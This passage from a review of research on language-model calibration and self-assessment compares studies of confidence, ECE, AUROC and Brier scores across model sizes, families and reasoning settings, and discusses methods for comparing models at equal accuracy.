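| | Confidence, both models | Small model's accuracy | Small model's ECE | Large model's accuracy | Large model's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Task B | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 85% | 0.05 |

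Neither model's ECE varies with accuracy from one task to the other. Yet the large model's lower ECE comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared calibration across models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. Among base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that answered without first reasoning in text, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

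Their explanation is that base models learn by minimising the logarithmic score on text. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its score, so training should remove the error whenever the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. This process doesn't depend directly on model size. The result therefore supports Kadavath and colleagues' view that accuracy need not drive calibration, but it shows no trend with size, at least for this kind of confidence. The size trend on multiple-choice questions may be specific to that format.

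The second reply is that P(True)'s AUROC also rose with size. Fixed endorsement rates can't produce this rise, since they give the same AUROC at every accuracy. But each model judged its own answers, and AUROC can rise or fall when the set of questions a model gets right changes. On the tasks where small models almost always failed, there were also very few right answers from which to estimate their AUROC.

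An experiment in the paper's appendix addresses part of this problem by having models of each size judge answers written by models of every other size. When the answers stayed the same, larger judges had higher AUROC, and neither accuracy nor the mix of questions could explain the difference. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. Larger models therefore had a harder task when judging their own answers, but they still did better than smaller models did on theirs.

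This is the paper's best evidence that something other than accuracy improved. But the improvement may reflect knowledge of the subject more than self-knowledge. A model that knows the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" whether or not it wrote that answer itself, and larger models know more facts of this kind.

### Later tests of the same measures

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between endorsed and overall accuracy in newer models, which they called "verifier gain". Their main comparison covered 21 models that had received further training after the base stage. When models checked their own answers, the more accurate ones did not have larger gains. This alone does not show that they checked less well, because the gap tends to shrink at high accuracy.

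The error rates are more informative. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, while larger models were less likely to reject right ones. Both changes would occur if stronger models simply accepted more answers, right or wrong, so discrimination may have changed little. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains in the strongest families, whose models often already checked themselves while solving the problem. A second check is likely to miss the errors that the first one missed. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked themselves in this way in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

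P(True) has also done poorly in some recent models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. Gemini's AUROC was 0.507 with P(True) and 0.812 with its stated confidence.

Kapikiran and colleagues tested P(True) on five models from different families and found that the trend with size depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.71 and Ministral-3-3B, the smallest model, had 0.57. On open-ended versions of MMLU questions, Ministral had the higher AUROC, 0.67 compared with 0.62 for GPT-4.1, although it answered only 35% of them correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 56% correctly.

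GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three of their tests, which is no better than chance. Yet the average log-probability of the tokens in its answers gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, so the answers carried information about their correctness that P(True) did not capture. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since it asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and a wrong answer can meet most of that description.

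The effects of size and model family are hard to separate in such comparisons. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking improved between Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but that a DeepSeek model with 8 billion was not similarly reliable. The 2022 study avoided this problem by testing only one family. But apart from a brief calibration test on models with further training, it covered only base models, which few people use directly.

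## Later studies that disagree about larger and newer models

The 2022 study compared four base models from one developer. Since 2025, researchers have run similar comparisons on assistants, reasoning models and agents from many developers. Some found that larger or newer models assess themselves better, and others found no such trend. The studies differ in their tasks, their metrics and the kind of confidence they measure. Accuracy also rose far more with size in some studies than in others.

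### Two calibration studies with opposite conclusions

In May 2025, Tao and colleagues reported that larger models generally give more reliable confidence. The models answered MMLU-Pro questions with a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, in one reply. Tao and colleagues compared similarly trained versions of Qwen3 to isolate the effect of size. The table gives the results for stated confidence, with reasoning mode switched off. The sum of accuracy and ECE (not in the paper) is an upper limit on mean confidence, as with Shen's models.

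| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 | 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.898 | 0.584 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.691 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 | 0.712 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.898 | 0.704 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.689 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.435. The sum of accuracy and ECE stayed between 0.90 and 0.93, so the models probably stated about 90% confidence on average at every size. ECE would have fallen by almost the same amount if every model had always stated 90% confidence.

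The AUROC column is better evidence of improvement, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Lucky guesses can't explain the smallest model's score of 0.526, because a model with 24.8% accuracy on ten-option questions could still reach about 0.83 if it always knew when it was guessing. Beyond 8 billion parameters, AUROC fell slightly while ECE kept improving.

The results also depended on how Tao and colleagues measured confidence. When they used token probabilities instead, AUROC rose less regularly, from 0.570 in the smallest model to 0.688 in the largest, with a dip to 0.572 at 8 billion parameters. When they used hedging words, AUROC fell as model size increased, partly because the small models gave malformed answers.

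In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) concluded that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. They asked eight models from three families about medical images such as X-rays. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Their main score was adaptive calibration error (ACE), a version of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of predictions.

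| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.226 |
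| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.293 |

Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family on three groupings of the questions. Calibration improved in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worsened in 7, and the average error rose by 0.012.

Accuracy barely improved with size in this study. The largest Qwen3-VL model was 9 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, but also 9 points more confident. LLaVA-NeXT gained 4 points of accuracy and 11 of confidence, and the largest InternVL3 model was less accurate than the middle one. The two studies differed in how much accuracy rose relative to confidence. The choice of score doesn't explain their disagreement, because both used a form of calibration error.

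### Predicting success before writing code

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on how confident models are before they attempt a task. In the first, they showed each model a Python problem and asked how likely the model was to solve it in one attempt. They warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Separately, each model attempted all 1,140 problems.

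They ordered the Llama, GPT and Claude models by general capability within each family. Overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model but showed no trend in the other two families. AUROC was above chance for most models but trended upward only in the Claude family. It started low there, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Claude's overconfidence could have fallen because newer models stated lower probabilities or because they solved more problems. Barkan and colleagues don't say which. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, since the capability score they use to order the models includes accuracy on the same set of coding problems. For GPT and Llama, the lack of a trend suggests that stated confidence rose roughly as fast as accuracy.

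The MMLU-Pro results of Tao and colleagues include models from the same three families:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.421 | 0.498 | 0.919 | 0.525 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.603 | 0.297 | 0.900 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.901 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.601 | 0.286 | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.208 | 0.934 | 0.706 |
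| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.761 | 0.168 | 0.929 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.967 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.449 | 0.361 | 0.810 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 0.282 | 0.892 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.722 | 0.165 | 0.887 | 0.712 |

Among the Claude models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 36 points while the limit on mean confidence fell by only 2, so higher accuracy explains nearly all of their better calibration there. The same may be true of the coding problems, but MMLU-Pro is a different task, and the models estimated their confidence on it after answering.

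The two studies also agree on discrimination for two of the model families. Claude's AUROC rose steeply from a low start in both studies. The GPT models showed no clear gain with size in either, and on MMLU-Pro both mini models outscored their larger counterparts. The studies disagree about Llama, whose AUROC rose with size on MMLU-Pro but showed no trend on the coding problems. This difference must come from the task, the kind of confidence or the versions tested.

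### Contracts with a fixed success rate

For the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues selected 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and left out the other 676. They offered each model nine problems in a row as contracts, which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined each contract. It could see all its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

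Nine contracts have 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems. Each model went through all of them, so half of the contracts it saw were solvable for it. For GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced problems that no longer fitted. A model that accepted every contract or none would earn nothing on average, and one that perfectly predicted which problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

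Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to make money, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, which is the ideal rate. Its stated confidence fell only somewhat, and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT 4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but its confidence and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Profits rose most for the Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

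For example, suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 60% of the solvable contracts and 20% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% confidence to all the others. Its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only those at 95%, it earns (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 20 cents per contract, although its ability to tell which ones it can solve has not improved. Being more selective increases its earnings only because its confidence already contained some information about which contracts were solvable. With an AUROC of 0.5, it would earn nothing at any threshold.

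Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their stated probabilities. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and declined those below it. The thresholds were higher than the 50% at which a risk-neutral contractor would start accepting, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. For example, a model with a threshold of 80% behaves as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. Another possibility is that the models discounted their stated probabilities. If a model succeeds about half the time when it states 80%, then 80% is a sensible threshold even without risk aversion.

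The instructions may also have encouraged this caution. They told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. Still, every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50% after repeated failures.

More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Differences in accuracy can't explain these results, because all the models had the same success rate on nearly the same problems. But since every model could solve the same problems, a model could predict perfectly by recognizing which problems are hard in general. The excluded problems, which some models solved and others failed, are the ones that could show whether a model knows its own particular strengths.

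### Estimates during long tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a fault in real software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could take up to 70 actions per task. They estimated their chance of success after each action and again after submitting their work.

Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first action for only four of the ten models.

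The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also kept rising slowly on tasks they would fail, so by the end the two groups were harder to tell apart by confidence than at the start. Several Sonnet models discriminated better again when they reflected on their submitted work.

The four models in the experiment with reasoning switched on (o1, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were no better than the other models at predicting success or updating their predictions, and were sometimes worse. GPT 5.1's AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at the start when reasoning was off, but not when it used a medium amount of reasoning. Models that solved more of the tasks typically didn't have a higher AUROC, although each model's AUROC also depends on which tasks it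 solved.

### Terminal tasks and task types

In their October 2026 study of terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, using the average of five estimates as each forecast. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the small models, mainly because it solved more tasks. Its Brier score there was about half that of Qwen3.5-9B.

The last two columns of the table are not in the paper. One gives the Brier score a model would get if every estimate equaled its overall success rate. The other gives the score it would get if its average overconfidence were subtracted from every estimate, which lowers the Brier score by the square of that overconfidence.

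| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Always stating success rate | After subtracting overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

None of the models' original estimates beat the constant forecast. After the subtraction, all three are within about 0.02 of it, and rounding in the published figures could explain much of the remaining gap. The differences in Brier score therefore come almost entirely from overconfidence and the success rate. GLM-5.2 may still rank tasks better than the small models do, but the paper doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

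The same study has stronger evidence that the large model was better at judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score the same 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and took the attempt it scored highest. Choosing at random would succeed on 42.0% of the tasks, and always choosing a successful attempt where one existed would succeed on 85.0%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded on 64.6%, which is 53% of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. The small models got 28% and 31% of the way.

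GLM-5.2 also did best on attempts by the other two models and on the harder benchmark, although its lead there was sometimes small. As in the 2022 experiment where models judged one another's answers, accuracy and the mix of tasks can't explain this advantage, but greater knowledge of the subject might. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, although only one succeeded.

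Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compared how well a model's confidence predicts whether a single answer is correct with how well it predicts accuracy on a whole task type. They tested three small models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, and used the probability a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. For task types, they correlated each model's mean confidence on each set with its accuracy on that set.

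| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Task-type ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B was better than Qwen3-1.7B on every measure based on single questions, but worse at ranking the task types (0.607 versus 0.679). The lower ranking score is weak evidence of a decline, because with only seven task types, swapping two neighbors in the ranking could produce the whole difference.

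The newer Qwen3.5-4B was best on every measure, and its lead over Qwen3-4B in ECE was larger than the gap between the two Qwen3 models. Its architecture and training also differ from Qwen3-4B's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

Cho and colleagues also estimated each model's accuracy on a task type by grading a few of its answers. For Qwen3-4B, the estimate from four graded answers was off by 16 percentage points on average. The model's mean confidence was a worse guide to its accuracy, off by 24 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, mean confidence was off by only 6 points, which was better than an estimate from 16 graded answers.

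### Does more reasoning help?

Tao and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved the confidence of Qwen3 models. The table gives their results for stated confidence with reasoning switched on.

| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.415 | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| 1.7B | 0.695 | 0.249 | 0.686 |
| 4B | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.783 |
| 8B | 0.840 | 0.073 | 0.764 |
| 14B | 0.829 | 0.096 | 0.750 |
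| 32B | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.733 |

With reasoning turned on, the models' ECE fell at every size, and their AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.10 at every size except the smallest. Tao and colleagues argue that reasoning improves confidence without needing higher accuracy, but accuracy also rose by 14 to 30 points. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning and the 32-billion-parameter model without it were both right about 70% of the time. Their ECEs were 0.249 and 0.228, and their AUROCs were 0.686 and 0.689, so at similar accuracy both scores were almost the same despite the nineteenfold difference in size and the different reasoning modes.

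Tao and colleagues dropped replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer, which may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning models reached the limit especially often, and if the questions they left unanswered were harder than average, dropping those replies raised their accuracy and lowered their ECE.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly and found little effect. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, they asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of people in a country with high blood pressure. For each statistic, the models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The nine models that could reason answered at low, medium and high effort where the settings allowed.

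The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort produced wider ranges, but when Hobor and colleagues pooled the models, these didn't contain the true value significantly more often. The comparison is imperfect because some models answered different numbers of questions at different effort settings. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its allowance 89% of the time before it could answer.

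Larger models' ranges contained the true value more often, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But coverage depends on accuracy, much as ECE does. Opus's typical error was about 23% of the true value and Haiku's was about 90%, so if both had always given ranges of 30% on either side of their estimates, Opus's would have contained the true value far more often. The result therefore doesn't show that Opus was better at estimating its own likely error. The ranges also express uncertainty about facts in the world, not about whether the model will succeed at a task.

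More recent results on mathematical proofs are also irregular. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) covers 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, and its main calibration score is a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol proved more problems at each higher level of effort (12.1%, 15.6% and 18.1%), but its calibration error was lowest at the middle level (11.7, 4.3 and 10.8 percentage points).

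Earlier studies of reasoning also disagree. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which calibration improved when models reasoned longer before the judgment, while Hobor and colleagues cite one in which longer reasoning made overconfidence worse. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the smallest reasoning models in some families discriminate best. The study behind that finding suggests that larger models write more intermediate steps, which makes their work harder to evaluate, but it tested models only on manipulating digits.

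### Frontier models in 2026

The newest models can still be very overconfident on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometry and analysis and put its chance of settling each one at 50% or more. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87 (10.3%), with proofs checked by computer.

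| Stated chance | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

ECE was 0.513, slightly worse than the 0.497 that Shen's smallest model scored on grade-school science questions. That model had half a billion parameters and couldn't have made progress on any of these conjectures, so comparing ECE across different tasks reveals little about how sophisticated the models are. The Brier score was 0.351, and the square of the average overconfidence accounts for about three quarters of it.

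Some of the excess comes from how the problems were selected. A forecaster whose errors averaged zero across all open conjectures would still look overconfident on the ones it chose as promising, because it would tend to choose those whose chances it had overestimated.

The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts contained some information. But with only nine successes, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the successes were related. One argument settled two linked problems, and another settled three.

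Other studies have found similar overconfidence on practical work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks, of which frontier models solve 23% to 44%. Before starting, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, which left almost no variation for ranking the tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models on answering questions from documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or higher. In the simpler version of the test, those answers had a mean confidence of 98.5% and were right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.

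Comparisons between model generations are more encouraging. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of questions. AUROC rose by about 0.02 on two sets and from 0.617 to 0.748 on the third. On the third set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ECE than Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.075 compared with 0.159) but a lower AUROC (0.670 compared with 0.748), so which model assessed itself better depends on the measure.

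On the proofs in *TCSAlgBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2 to 5 percentage points more problems than GPT-5.5 at the same effort, and its calibration error was 6 to 15 points lower. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in calibration. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration error, at about 2 points, but this is easy to achieve for a model that solves only about 2% of the problems.

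Easy tests cause the opposite problem. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROC for OpenAI models on 108 diagnostic questions. GPT-5 scored 0.919 and GPT-5 nano scored 0.644, but the older GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873, well above the more accurate GPT-4.1 mini at 0.786. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC was undefined.

### Measure, task or model?

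The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion within a single study, as it does for the larger Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The task affects calibration mainly by changing accuracy, as in the contrast between MMLU-Pro and the medical images. It can also change discrimination a great deal. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on one broad test of knowledge. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about this model just by choosing different subjects.

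The effect of size still differs between model families when the test and the measure are the same. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), models could keep or withdraw each answer, and the score was the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. The score fell with size in the Qwen family, from 30.1 points at 80 billion parameters to 11.2 at 480 billion, although the largest model was a version specialized for code. It rose from 17.1 to 27.7 points between the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models, and stayed between 16.7 and 18.3 in Gemma models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Because models could only keep or withdraw an answer, AUROC is ½ plus half the score, so it fell from about 0.65 to 0.56 in the Qwen models and rose from about 0.59 to 0.64 in the GPT models.

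Studies of the same family agree more often when they cover the same sizes. Between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Qwen3's AUROC rose in both Tao's and Cho's tests, even though they used different questions and sources of confidence. Srey and colleagues also found that AUROC generally rose with size when Qwen3 models judged factual statements. The improvement among small Qwen3 models is therefore fairly well supported, but it doesn't extend to the larger Qwen models in the keep-or-withdraw test, and some other families don't show it.

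| Study | Measure | Conclusion about size, generation or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | ECE and AUROC, after answering | ECE fell with size in Qwen3, mostly because accuracy rose; AUROC rose up to 8B, then slipped |
| Byun and colleagues | Adaptive calibration error, from repeated answers | No consistent change with size; accuracy rose little |
| Barkan and colleagues, coding problems | Overconfidence and AUROC, in advance | Both improved in newer Claude models, with no trend in GPT or Llama |
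| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Profit and AUROC at a 50% success rate | Some models learned to decline more; AUROC changed little |
| Barkan and colleagues, software tasks | Overconfidence and AUROC during the task | Reasoning models did no better than others |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Overconfidence and Brier score, in advance | The large model scored better, mainly through a higher success rate |
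| Cho and colleagues | AUROC, ECE, Brier score and ranking of task types | Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-1.7B on single questions but not on task types |
| Hobor and colleagues | Coverage of 95% ranges | Better in larger models, which were also more accurate; no clear gain from effort |
| *TCSAlgBench* | Calibration error on proofs | Lower in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5; irregular with effort |
| *Confidence Comes from Experience* | ECE and AUROC of stated confidence | Both improved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash |
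| *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* | Withdrawal of wrong answers compared with right ones | Rose with size in GPT-5.4, fell in Qwen and stayed flat in Gemma |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in advance | One frontier model was overconfident by 51 points but ranked problems somewhat better than chance |

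## Ways to compare models at equal accuracy

In most studies of scale, the larger model was also more accurate, so its better self-assessment score could have come from accuracy alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can make metacognition look high by accident. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by choosing which tasks to score, adjusting the confidences or the scores, and testing whether a model predicts its own success better than another model predicts it.

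### Scoring only shared successes and failures

One way to compare models at equal accuracy is to keep only the tasks that all of them solved or all of them failed. Every model then has the same outcomes to forecast, so accuracy and the uncertainty part of the Brier score are the same for all of them.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared models of 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters at equal accuracy. They measured confidence with probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on 1,000 easy questions and tested it on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro. All three models were right on 780 of these questions and wrong on another 656, so each had an accuracy of 54.3% on this combined set. On the same set, the Brier score got much worse from 8 to 12 billion parameters and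 slightly worse again at 14 billion. Hager and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is held constant.

On the full test, the order was reversed. The table gives the results for probes that read the model's state after it answered. Accuracy plus ECE, a sum the paper doesn't report, is again the upper limit on mean confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
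|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.423 | 0.821 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.526 | 0.387 | 0.932 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.680 | 0.265 | 0.941 | 0.683 |

The selection of questions could explain the reversal, because it raised Llama's accuracy by 18 percentage points and lowered Phi-4's by 14. If each probe's mean confidence had stayed at the limit in the table, overconfidence on the shared questions would be about 28 points for Llama, 39 for Gemma and 40 for Phi-4. The increase would be large from Llama to Gemma and small from Gemma to Phi-4, similar to the trend in the Brier score.

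The same thing happens to the two perfectly calibrated models in the example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks. If their successes are independent within each difficulty group, both succeed on about 140 tasks and both fail on about 32, so each has an accuracy of 81% on those tasks. The small model's mean confidence on them is 63% and the large model's is 90%, so the small one looks underconfident by 19 points and the large one overconfident by 9. This happens because keeping only the tasks where the models have the same outcome removes mostly failures from the weaker model and mostly successes from the stronger one.

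This selection distorts AUROC less. In the example, both models have an AUROC of 0.94 on the shared tasks, which correctly reflects that they rank the difficulty groups identically. On all 300 tasks, their AUROCs are 0.856 and 0.758.

The selection also discards the most informative questions. The accuracies in the table imply that it removed at least 32% of the test questions, including every question that one model could answer and another couldn't. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions are probably the very easy and the very hard ones. A model could assess itself well on these by estimating how hard each question is in general, without using any information about its own strengths.

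Three models from three developers can't establish a trend with model size. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the probes. When they trained probes on deliberately weakened copies of each model and applied them to the originals, the Brier score showed no consistent trend.

### Giving each model tasks it solves equally often

Another approach is to choose a separate set of tasks for each model, with easier tasks for weaker models, so that all the models have the same success rate. This equalizes accuracy without removing the tasks on which models differ, but the models are no longer tested on the same tasks.

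In the running example, one could give the small model 50 easy and 50 medium tasks and the large model the 100 hard ones. Each would solve 70%. The small model's AUROC would be 0.738, because its stated confidence would be 90% on the easy tasks and 50% on the medium ones. The large model's AUROC would be 0.5, because its tasks don't vary in difficulty and its stated confidence would be 70% on all of them. Someone who saw only these results would wrongly conclude that the large model could not discriminate. Matching the spread of difficulty as well as the average would help, but that requires knowing how hard each task is for each model.

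One can also keep all of a strong model's failures and delete successes at random until the success rate is 50%. Random deletion leaves AUROC unchanged on average but distorts measured calibration. The large model in the example would be left with 42 failures and 42 successes, with a mean confidence of 82%, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear overconfident by 32 points. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, every model had nearly the same tasks and a 50% success rate, but this required leaving out the problems that some models solved and others failed.

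Occasionally two models have the same accuracy on the same tasks without any selection. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano each answered 94.4% of 108 diagnostic questions correctly. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.046 higher, but each model made only six errors. If confidence in correct and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the 95% margins of error for AUROC are roughly ±0.11 for GPT-5 and ±0.14 for GPT-4.1 nano, both more than twice the difference. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't help much when both models answer almost every question correctly.

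### Recalibrating before comparing

One can also keep the tasks the same, recalibrate each model on some graded tasks, and compare the models on the rest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the theory behind this comparison, dividing a score into calibration error, which the best possible correction would remove, and refinement error, which would remain.

Minderer and colleagues used 20% of their ordinary test pictures to fit a temperature for each image classifier, and the other 80% to compare the classifiers. This correction revealed some patterns within and between families that differences in average confidence had hidden. After the correction, one small classifier's ECE barely changed as the number of training pictures increased 300-fold. It was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with three increasingly large training sets.

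Recalibration removes the simplest false trend in ECE. If three versions of a model always state 90% confidence but solve 50%, 70% and 90% of their tasks, recalibration changes their confidence to 50%, 70% and 90%, and each then has an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores still differ, at 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, because refinement error depends partly on the base rate. Comparisons after recalibration should therefore use AUROC, or resolution divided by uncertainty, both of which show that none of the three versions can discriminate.

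Even these measures depend on the spread of difficulty, and recalibration doesn't remove that dependence. Shen proved that a strictly increasing correction can't change the ranking of tasks, so the two models in the running example would keep their different AUROCs. Such a correction also can't repair a ranking that is partly backwards. If a model succeeds more often when it states 60% than when it states 80%, a repair would have to reverse the order of those two values.

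The correction must also suit the tasks used to compare the models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a language model to predict whether other models' answers were right. When they moved it to a new dataset, recalibrating it on 5% of the tasks gave it the same ECE as a predictor trained on that dataset. A correction fitted without graded tasks from the new dataset can mislead. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. The predictions followed accuracy only on questions similar to the training data. On other questions, they followed how consistently a model gave the same answer, which is a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake.

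### Comparing residuals

A statistical alternative is to estimate the score one would expect from a model's accuracy and then see whether the model does better or worse. Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line across their classifiers:

expected score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × classification error

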